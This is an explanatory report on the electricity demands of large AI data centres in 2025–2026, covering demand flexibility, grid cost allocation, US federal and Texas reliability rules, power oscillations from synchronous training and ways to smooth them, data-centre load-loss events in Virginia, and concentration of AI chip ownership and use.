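Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest. If data centres used less power during those hours, the existing grid could serve many more of them. According to Epoch AI, Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the United States had room for 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut back during those hours by a total of 0.25% of their annual consumption, equivalent to 22 hours at full power.

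In practice the cuts would mostly be partial and spread over more hours. A site could reduce its power by a quarter for 88 hours instead of shutting down for 22. The estimate is very large compared with expected growth. In their central case, Smith and colleagues project that average US data-centre demand will rise by about 52 GW between 2024 and 2030.

However, 76 GW is the spare capacity of the system as a whole, which is much easier to find than a safe connection at a particular site. The Duke estimate leaves out limits on individual transmission lines, so some power plants with spare capacity may be unable to deliver it. It also assumes that new users cut back whenever the grid needs them to, which an operator can rely on only if contracts or remote controls enforce it. Data centres will also have to share the spare capacity with other users. The forecasts that Smith and colleagues cite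 imply that all other US demand will grow by 926 TWh by 2030, twice the growth in data-centre demand.

AI chips are expensive to leave idle, but agreeing to cut back is still clearly worthwhile for a developer that would otherwise wait years for a connection, provided the cuts stay as rare as 22 hours a year. A one-gigawatt site that costs $40 billion to $50 billion and lasts five years costs about $1 million per hour, so the lost hours would cost about $22 million a year. If the agreement brings the connection forward by one month, the site gains 730 hours, about as many as it would lose in 33 years.

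In a 2025 field test in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI used software to cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours during peak demand, while keeping the most urgent jobs within agreed limits on speed. The cluster was about a thousandth of the size of today's largest sites and ran a chosen mix of jobs. The test is good evidence that the control method works, but weak evidence that a gigawatt campus could do the same in the middle of a frontier training run.

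Some AI work is much easier to interrupt:

| Work | How it can cut back | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts for reinforcement learning | Pause some of the machines | Fewer attempts per hour |
| Inference without a deadline | Wait until the peak is over | Later results |
| Inference for waiting users | Send requests to another region | Spare capacity elsewhere, slightly slower answers |
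| Synchronous pre-training | Slow all chips, or save progress and stop | The whole run slows down or stops |
| Training with DiLoCo methods | Let one site drop out | That site's share of the work |

Using several sites can therefore help or hurt. Suppose each of 23 sites has to stop for 22 hours a year, with no two stopping at the same time. A synchronous run that needs every site would lose 506 hours, or 5.8% of the year. If the remaining sites could carry on, the cluster would lose only 0.25% of its capacity. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo tests, in which groups of chips left and rejoined during training, suggest that this is possible, though only for small models so far. If all the sites are in one region and stop during the same heat wave, the synchronous run loses only 22 hours, but the cluster no longer has the advantage of drawing on different grids.

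Some developers can already connect sooner by being flexible about their use of grid power. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power transmission between US states, told PJM to create new services for data centres next to power plants. One is a temporary connection that PJM can interrupt. Under the previous rules, such a data centre would probably have had to wait for every grid upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. A site that generates most of its own power could also reserve less grid capacity and avoid some upgrades.

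### Who pays for the grid?

New data centres don't necessarily raise other customers' bills. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a large customer that uses power steadily can lower the cost per kilowatt-hour if the grid has spare capacity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* compares this to an airline filling seats on a regular route. Where capacity is tight, serving the customer requires new investment, and prices may rise. Kauf finds no simple relation between growth in demand and electricity prices across US states and other countries from 2019 to 2024. But most of today's largest AI campuses opened after that period, so this finding is weak evidence about their effect on prices.

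Through its capacity auctions, PJM pays power plant owners to be available at future peaks, and customers throughout the region share the cost. The main auction price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $329 for 2026/27. PJM bought 138,318 MW for 2028/29, and at that volume each extra $100 per megawatt-day adds about $5 billion a year to bills. Because PJM buys for the demand it forecasts, a planned data centre can raise prices before it uses any power, even if the developer later cancels it.

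Special tariffs for large users are meant to keep these costs away from other customers. They typically require long contracts, deposits and minimum payments. For example, AEP Ohio introduced a tariff in 2025 under which new large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects households if a project shrinks. It also makes reserving extra sites expensive, because a developer that reserves ten and uses seven still pays most of the bill for the other three.

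Developers and utilities don't always agree on these terms. In August 2026 Microsoft argued before FERC that data-centre agreements in Wisconsin fail to protect other customers, according to Utility Dive (2026). Microsoft is building its largest Fairwater campus in the state. Separately, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to block a data centre.

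SpaceX has pledged to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for Colossus 3. That is $600 per kilowatt for a 6 GW site, less than 2% of what Spencer and Singh estimate an AI data centre costs per kilowatt. State regulators still have to approve the supply agreements.

### Federal rules in late 2026

The United States has no national rule for connecting large data centres to the grid. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider one for users above 20 MW, according to FERC's page on the proposal. On 18 June 2026 the commission instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or change them. The order stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026).

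FERC's orders call for five kinds of reform, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*. Among other things, grid operators must show that they can stop utilities and AI companies from shifting infrastructure costs to ordinary customers, according to Tamborrino and Kirkland (2026) in *FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers*. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026) argues that separate orders let each region keep its own design and carry less risk of lawsuits than a national rule. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to provide them, Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

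On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large users. The plan would have let PJM cut power to data centres that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC found that it intruded on the powers of the states and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). This makes it harder for grid operators to require flexible demand than for data centres to offer it, at least at the federal level.

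The major grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focus on flexible demand, clearer costs and rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity. The five operators' plans differ (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*), so a developer with sites in several regions will probably have to follow several sets of rules.

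Many of the largest sites are outside these reforms. FERC's orders cover only the six regional operators it regulates, and large parts of the South and West have no such operator. Texas has its own grid, which is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction. Three of the five largest operating AI data centres in the United States, Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta, are outside the regions the orders cover, as is the proposed Colossus 3. The other two, New Carlisle in Indiana and Prometheus in Ohio, are inside them. Linklaters notes that FERC may still address the areas without a regional operator.

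### Local opposition

Public opinion has also become an obstacle. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The same page cites a Pew Research Center survey from July and August in which 54% thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up sharply from 39% in January. The Gallup and Pew questions differ, so their results aren't directly comparable.

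Opponents have also blocked or delayed construction, affecting 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to a count cited by Spencer and Singh. National governments can halt construction too. Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 and has since reopened applications for only 200 MW.

Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes asked Cochise County to postpone its planning commission's vote on Colossus 3. The county drafted a reply that questioned her authority to ask, according to Voltgrid News. SpaceX has promised 1,000 jobs and says it will use treated wastewater and dry cooling, which would spare the area's groundwater.

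Spreading a cluster over several sites leads to more such disputes, but the developer loses less if any one site is rejected. If every site had an independent 20% chance of rejection, a developer with one campus would have a 20% chance of getting nothing. With ten sites, it would have an 11% chance of getting all of them, but on average it would get eight. Real decisions aren't independent, since a campaign in one county can inspire others and a state can stop many projects at once. Smaller sites may also attract less opposition, though a 300 MW data centre is still a very large industrial building.

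### China, Europe and the Gulf

China can move power over long distances more easily than the United States. Some of its high-voltage direct-current lines carry over 10 GW, according to Epoch AI. Its "East Data, West Compute" programme also moves computing work from the crowded east to the west, and in 2025 China upgraded a large fibre network to support it. That year it registered 42 GPU clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. Factors other than power also limit growth there. Spencer and Singh report that senior officials have warned against overinvestment and that developers have cancelled many projects.

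Europe has been adding data centres more slowly than the world average. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years, and Spencer and Singh estimate that planned projects amount to 2.3 times current capacity. Grid connections are a serious constraint, and the queues for them contain far more projects than developers are likely to build. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

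A few very large projects dominate the Middle East's planned data-centre capacity, which totals almost 10 GW. The gigawatt-scale projects alone are about ten times as large as everything now installed in the region. Most of the planned projects are at an early stage, so cancelling one would change the regional forecast. The 2026 conflict has also added the risk of attack. Attacks have damaged gas facilities in Qatar, and Spencer and Singh report that data centres have become targets in conflict zones. A developer with sites in several countries would have less to lose at any one of them.

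## Why can an AI cluster unsettle the grid, and what prevents it?

An AI cluster can unsettle the grid in two ways. First, during synchronous training, thousands of chips compute and pause together, so the site's power demand rises and falls every few seconds. Developers can smooth these swings with software, chip settings or batteries. Second, when grid voltage briefly dips, many data centres may switch to backup power at once, leaving power plants generating more electricity than is being used. Texas now requires most new large sites to stay connected through short disturbances, but similar rules for other parts of the United States were not yet in force in early December 2026.

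### How large are the swings?

Chips draw the most power while they compute. While they wait for gradients from other chips, or save a copy of the model, they may use little more than when idle. In a synchronous run, all the chips switch between these phases at almost the same time. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), which describes a Meta cluster, reports that the power peaks of different GPUs and racks are only milliseconds apart.

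The example below uses typical H100 values from *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). In each 5-second step of a job on 100,000 GPUs, the chips compute for 4 seconds and wait for 1. Dividing by 0.9 allows for losses in the power supplies.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power while computing | 100,000 × 700 W ÷ 0.9 | 77.8 MW |
| Power while waiting | 100,000 × 100 W ÷ 0.9 | 11.1 MW |
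| Swing | Difference between the two | 66.7 MW |
| Average power | 4/5 of the first plus 1/5 of the second | 64.4 MW |
| Frequency | One cycle every 5 seconds | 0.2 Hz |

Such an abrupt pattern also contains faster oscillations. Mathematically, it is a sum of smooth waves at 0.2 Hz and its multiples. The wave at *n* times the basic frequency has an amplitude of

(2Δ*P*/*nπ*) × |sin(*nπd*)|

where Δ*P* is the swing and *d* is the share of time the chips spend computing. In the example this gives 25 MW at 0.2 Hz, 20 MW at 0.4 Hz and 13 MW at 0.6 Hz. A run can therefore disturb the grid at several times its step rate, which matters for jobs like Meta's with steps of about 20 seconds.

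Real jobs produce sustained swings of tens of megawatts at 0.05 to 1 Hz, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). Swings could be larger at bigger sites. At Colossus 2, they would reach about 500 MW if one job used the whole site, GPUs drew half of the site's IT power, and GPU demand fell as steeply as in the example. Overlapping communication with computation makes the dips in demand shorter or shallower. Inference causes no similar pattern, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

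### Why do some frequencies matter more than others?

Generators on a grid behave a little like heavy weights connected by springs. After a disturbance, they oscillate against each other at certain natural frequencies until the motion dies down. A load that pulses at one of these frequencies adds a push in every cycle, so even a modest load can build up a large oscillation.

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a joint study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, distinguish three ranges:

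| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Groups of generators in distant regions, connected by long lines |
| About 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants |
| About 7 to over 100 Hz | Sections of a turbine and generator, twisting the shaft between them |

The team recorded the power use of a large training job on H100 racks and found that most of the energy in the fluctuations was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. That range overlaps the first two rows but is well below the third, so the recording is stronger evidence of a risk to the transmission system than to turbine shafts. The study warns of both risks because other jobs may pulse faster, and repeated twisting can wear out or break a shaft.

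In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida caused grid oscillations that stopped only when operators took it out of service. The plant's power swings were about 200 MW, which Choukse and colleagues note is less than a large training job could produce. The incident caused no serious disruption, and they report no case of a training run damaging a generator. But *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz.

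Starting or stopping a job can also change a site's demand faster than power plants can adjust. Plants can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to Nvidia. Utilities may therefore limit how many megawatts a site can add or drop per second, and how much its demand can fluctuate in the short term.

### Four ways to smooth the load

Software can give idle chips extra work. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that checks each GPU's activity every millisecond. When activity drops, Firefly starts matrix multiplications whose results nobody needs, and it backs off when the real work resumes. Training slowed by less than 5%, but the monitoring used many processor cores. The training job and the filler work also share part of the GPU's software, so a fault in one can crash the other.

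Meta chose a simpler version that runs all the time. The filler program times its own instructions and gives way when they slow down, because the slowdown means the training job needs the chip. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%. On a cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs, it removed the training pulses completely, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*.

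The chips can also limit their own power changes. On Nvidia's GB200, an operator can set how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum level for the duration of the job, and how long the chip stays at that level after work stops. In a simulation based on the recorded H100 job, a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. For a site that otherwise uses a constant gigawatt, the extra energy would cost about $55 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour, which is little compared with the price of the chips.

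The floor can't go above 90%, and chips can briefly exceed their rated power by 10%, so a fifth of the rated power can still fluctuate. That is too much for a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW. The feature also wears out. Choukse and colleagues think its expected life is reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use. Oracle uses filler work instead.

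Storage in the racks wastes much less energy. It charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute. Smoothing the power swings in the example completely would take about 15 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of usable storage for the whole cluster. Peak demand would fall from 78 to 64 MW, so the same grid connection could serve more chips. But starts and stops need far more storage. If the utility allowed a change of 1 MW per second, covering the full rise from 11 to 78 MW would take about 620 kWh. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend using rack storage for the swings within each step and chip limits for starts and stops. *EasyRider* (2026) tests a rack-level system that needs no changes to the training software, but its prototype handles only 10 kilowatts.

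A battery for the whole site can smooth out longer changes in power demand, but the power equipment between the battery and the racks still has to handle every swing.

The next table applies the four remedies to the 100,000-GPU example, assuming its chips have the GB200's settings. The energy figures are higher than in the simulation because the example's chips drop almost to idle for a fifth of the time.

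| Remedy | Remaining swing | Extra energy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work on idle chips | Near zero | 21% | Slows training slightly and can be less reliable |
| Chip limits with a 90% floor | 16 MW | 18% | Can't meet the tightest limits and wears out |
| Storage in racks | Near zero | Only storage losses | Too small for starts and stops |
| Battery at the site | Near zero on the grid side | Only storage losses | Leaves internal equipment exposed |

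Choukse and colleagues propose, as a last resort, a monitor that detects dangerous frequencies and responds by first slowing the chips, then cutting power to parts of the site. Cutting too much at once could also harm the grid, since a sudden loss of load is the other main danger.

### When data centres leave the grid together

A short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage nearby until protective equipment disconnects the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Most customers barely notice, but data centres have sensitive electronics, so they switch to batteries or flywheels and, if necessary, start backup generators. The computers keep running, but the grid loses their demand. Power plants then produce more power than the grid needs, which raises its frequency above the normal 60 Hz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines.

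On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrestor caused a short circuit on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes what followed in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025).

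Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, but voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres whose own equipment had disconnected them. Most of the loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip. Equipment at many of the sites was set to switch to backup power after a certain number of dips, typically three within a minute, and to stay there until someone reconnected the site by hand. That demand didn't return for hours. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 107% of normal, and operators brought both back under control.

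How soon a site returns to the grid also depends on its backup system. Battery systems usually return soon after the voltage recovers. Some sites use a flywheel to keep the power on while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch these systems back to the grid manually.

A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026, according to PJM. At 7:56 that morning, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid, and the resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net loss of about 3,800 MW, or 3.8%. The imbalance was back within limits in nine minutes, and NERC's standards allow 30.

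The second wave is worrying because it shows that one group of data centres can cause others to disconnect from the grid. But these events are evidence about data centres in general. Neither NERC nor PJM attributes them to AI training, and the same protection settings could cause the problem at a site running ordinary cloud services.

*NOGRR Comments* (2026), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, reports behaviour in Texas and Ireland similar to that in Virginia, and says that traditional large users mostly stay connected through the same dips. According to a NERC (2026) board paper, existing planning studies had not predicted the losses.

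### What do grid operators now require?

Texas has the most detailed rule in force. Since 1 August 2026, it has required large computing sites, including data centres and cryptocurrency mines, to "ride through" short disturbances, meaning that they stay connected. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) gives these minimum times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Over 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
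| 90–110% | No time limit |
| 80% to under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Under 35% | 0.15 seconds |

Sites must also stay connected indefinitely while the grid frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for almost five minutes when it is somewhat outside that range. During a deep voltage dip they may draw less power, but they generally have to return to at least 90% of their previous level within 2 seconds of the voltage recovering. If they have switched to another supply in the meantime, the limit is 0.5 seconds.

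The rule also bans schemes that disconnect a site solely because of the number of voltage dips. If a site's equipment makes such a scheme unavoidable, the site must withstand at least six dips in 90 seconds. A site that met these requirements would have stayed connected during the July 2024 event, which had six short dips in 82 seconds. The rule may do less to prevent a second wave of disconnections like the one in 2026, because until 2028 sites may disconnect if voltage stays above 108% of normal for 5 seconds and their equipment needs protection.

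Another gap is that the rule exempts sites that were already running by 14 November 2025, and some that had signed and funded agreements by then. They lose the exemption if they expand substantially. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) says exempt sites may have to use less power at times to protect the grid. A site that breaks the rule has 90 days to find the cause, 90 more to propose a solution and usually another 180 to carry it out. ERCOT can order it to disconnect sooner if the risk is imminent. Separately, the state's Senate Bill 6 provides for cutting large users' power in emergencies, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Update*.

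Industry groups dispute ERCOT's authority to regulate retail customers, and E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reported that lawsuits were possible. The rule covers only the response to grid disturbances, so it doesn't limit the regular swings in a training run's power demand.

NERC first relied on advice. In May 2026 it issued its most serious type of alert after observing sudden load losses and "significant oscillations", according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The alert calls for better computer models of large sites, studies, tests before the sites start up, fast recording of disturbances and direct communication with operators. But its seven actions aren't mandatory and carry no penalties, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

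On 16 July, six days before the largest Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year, as Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG*, notes. NERC (2026) drafted three:

- CLO-001 covers grid connections, studies and the data that engineers need to model a site.
- CLO-002 covers operating data and communications.
- CLO-003 covers protection settings and the recording of disturbances.

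The proposed reliability standards passed their final industry ballot in October and would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

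NERC's first standards won't set minimum ride-through times, so PJM filed its own ride-through proposal on 16 November. PJM expects NERC's minimum times to follow in 2027. PJM's September draft, *Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), also used a 50 MW threshold and treated projects already under way separately. It proposed voltage and frequency limits, and rules on how much power sites must draw during a disturbance and how they recover afterwards.

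Ramp limits still depend largely on the local utility. After the 2024 event, NERC recommended that agreements with large users specify how fast those users may reconnect, because 1,500 MW returning at once can strain the grid as much as losing it.

### Does spreading a run over several sites help?

Spreading a synchronous run over several sites doesn't stop its power swings, because all the sites wait for the same exchange. In Epoch AI's hypothetical 10 GW run, a signal takes about 0.5% of a step to travel around all 23 sites, so their loads would rise and fall almost together. If GPUs drew half of the power and stopped computing during each exchange, demand would fall by about 4 GW for a fifth of a second in every 5 seconds. By the formula above, the 0.2 Hz component of this swing alone would have an amplitude of more than 300 MW. Overlapping the exchange with computation would greatly reduce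 the swings.

Smaller sites put less strain on local lines and transformers, but their effect on the wider grid depends on where they are. In the slowest oscillations, generators in one region speed up while those in another slow down. Loads that pulse together reinforce each other if they are in the same region and partly cancel out if they are at opposite ends of the oscillation. A utility that studies only its own site could miss this. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are both on the eastern grid, so the power swings from a synchronous job across them could reinforce or partly cancel each other. Sites on separate grids, such as Atlanta and Abilene, would add much less to each other's swings.

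Splitting a training run across small sites could also weaken oversight of its power swings. Twenty-five 40 MW sites would each be below the 50 MW threshold in the NERC standards, yet their combined demand could swing like that of a one-gigawatt cluster.

DiLoCo methods make the sites much less synchronised because each site takes many steps alone. If 23 equal sites pulse at the same rate but at random times, their combined swing is typically about √23, or 4.8, times that of one site, compared with 23 times if they pulse together. The pulses may still line up occasionally, and each site still needs smoothing for its local grid. Choukse and colleagues also recommend less synchronous training. These comparisons are calculated, as nobody appears to have published measurements of the grid during a training run across several regions.

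Spreading sites out helps more against sudden losses of load. A short circuit lowers voltage mainly in the surrounding area, and the data centres that disconnected from the grid in July 2026 were all in one utility's territory. If the same capacity were spread over several regions, one failed line would be unlikely to disconnect all of it.

But synchronous training also links distant sites. If the chips at one site fail, those at the others soon run out of work and their power use falls too. In the 10 GW example, such a stall could remove about 4 GW of demand, slightly more than PJM lost in July 2026. Ride-through rules like the one in Texas wouldn't apply, because a grid disturbance wouldn't have caused the drop. The GB200's power settings could make the drop gradual if the operator has switched them on at every site.

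## Who controls the largest clusters, and what follows from that?

Five American companies own about 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI can count, yet some leading AI developers own almost none of the chips they use. A cluster's chip owner, landlord, tenants, power supplier and government each have some control over it, and several may be able to stop it from running. Training across several sites involves more landlords, utilities and governments, but the same company usually still owns the chips, so control is spread out much less than the buildings are.

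### Who can stop the work at Colossus 2?

SpaceXAI, the AI business of SpaceX, owns the chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI lists three users: Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI itself.

| Role | At Colossus 2 | What the role allows |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | SpaceXAI | Deciding who may use the chips, within its contracts |
| Building owner | Apparently SpaceXAI | Controlling entry, repairs and expansion |
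| Cloud operator | SpaceXAI | Assigning machines to customers and disconnecting them |
| Tenants | Anthropic, Cursor | Choosing what to train or run |
| Power supplier | SpaceX's gas turbines in Mississippi, and the Memphis utility for any grid power | Limiting or cutting the power |
| Government | Tennessee, Mississippi and the United States | Granting permits, enforcing laws |

SpaceXAI is unusual in having most of these roles. At Fairwater Atlanta, the data-centre company QTS built the site, Microsoft rents it and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably uses many of them, according to Epoch AI. Of the five largest sites in late 2026, only Meta's Prometheus seems to be used solely by the company that owns its chips.

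SpaceX started renting out chips because it had more than it needed. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) quotes an analyst who estimated that SpaceX's own model, Grok, earned less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. SpaceX still trains at Colossus 2, where Grok 5 was in training according to the company's May 2026 securities filing, quoted by Willison (2026).

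The terms have changed since then. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the two companies' filings, which cover capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2:

| | SpaceX filing, June 2026 | Anthropic filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
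| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Elon Musk has also written that SpaceX may "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Roytburg notes that the press release didn't mention this right and that it may not be in the contract. The ordinary exit clause probably matters more, because SpaceX could use it to end the first agreement by early April 2027 without having to show that Anthropic did anything wrong.

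Replacing that capacity would be difficult. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. It expects to spend about $46 billion on longer-term capacity from all other suppliers in the year to September 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*.

SpaceX depends on Anthropic too. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could easily find other users for the chips because chips were scarce. If the shortage ended, Anthropic would have the stronger position.

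A dispute over power supply can also affect tenants. In July 2026 a lawsuit sought a court order to shut down the turbines supplying Colossus 2 because SpaceX lacked permits for them, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*. Such an order could interrupt Anthropic's work, even though Anthropic doesn't own the turbines.

### How concentrated is AI computing power?

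Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns the most, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but not those from other designers, including several in China. Epoch AI says it hasn't found every owner of the chips covered. According to its methodology, it bases much of the split among companies on analysts' estimates and capital spending. The figures are a year old, and SpaceX has expanded greatly since.

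Use is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference:

| Developer | H100e, median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
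| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share of the world total at 10–15%. The five medians add up to 3.5 times OpenAI's, which implies a combined share of 35–53%, though Epoch AI thinks the true share is probably under half. The rest serves other cloud customers, smaller developers and uses such as recommending videos or choosing advertisements.

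The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies don't say how they divide their chips among AI research, other products and cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the chips it used, according to Epoch AI.

Data by country are weaker. American companies own at least 71% of the capacity Epoch AI counts, but some of their chips are abroad. The five largest sites are all in the United States. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Their dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and secret clusters were the most likely to be missing.

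### Can newcomers still enter?

By late October 2026, the same five companies had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports Bloomberg's count of $1.3 trillion in lease payments and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has committed more than $800 billion. Almost half of that is for data-centre leases that haven't started yet, and some payments extend over 30 years.

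Some of the money will go to other things, such as Meta's consumer devices and content licences for Alphabet and Amazon. The count also leaves out existing leases and debt, and Microsoft's purchase figures date from the end of June. The count therefore shows roughly how much the companies plan to spend, but it's a poor way to compare them.

Epoch AI puts the cost of Fairwater Atlanta, the fifth-largest site, at about $24 billion, and a newcomer would need about that much to build a similar one. Colossus 2 had cost about $36 billion by August. The newcomer would also have to compete for chips, transformers and turbines with companies that have already ordered years ahead.

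Renting makes entry easier. It let Anthropic become one of the three largest users while owning very little hardware. Even Google has agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That comes to about $30 billion in total, or about $8,400 per chip per month.

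Renting at this scale still requires very large spending commitments. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud suppliers and owes much of it even if its customers leave (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Few newcomers could get such contracts. Smaller companies can rent smaller clusters, but those aren't enough to compete in frontier pre-training.

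The commitments could eventually help newcomers if demand falls short of expectations. Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are already spending more cash than they take in, and Oracle doesn't expect that to change until 2028. Companies with long leases and idle chips would have good reason to rent the chips out cheaply. SpaceX's move into renting suggests as much, although its prices reflect a shortage.

### Does concentration make AI safer or more dangerous?

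Concentration could make oversight much more practical. A regulator could get information about 71% of the counted capacity from five companies, and cloud operators already track how many machines each customer uses so they can bill for them. But the other 29% is two to three times what OpenAI uses, enough for several frontier developers. An operator may also know how much computing a tenant uses without knowing what the tenant is training. The company best placed to report on Anthropic's use of Colossus 2 is also Anthropic's competitor.

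Large owners can also spread the cost of security over more chips. One per cent of Colossus 2's capital cost would be about $360 million, enough for guards, monitoring and a large team of security engineers, if the owner chose to spend it. Ten small companies would each have to hire specialists and repeat much of the work. But a very large site is a more valuable target, and one flaw in an operator's software can expose all its customers.

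The economic objection is that cloud companies can use their position against the developers that depend on them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first and learn about its plans (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The three companies and SpaceX account for at least $390 billion of Anthropic's cloud commitments.

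Competition among suppliers limits this power. Anthropic has spent years building software that moves work among Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. The largest site has also changed often. Epoch AI notes that sites built for SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each been the largest at some point since August 2024.

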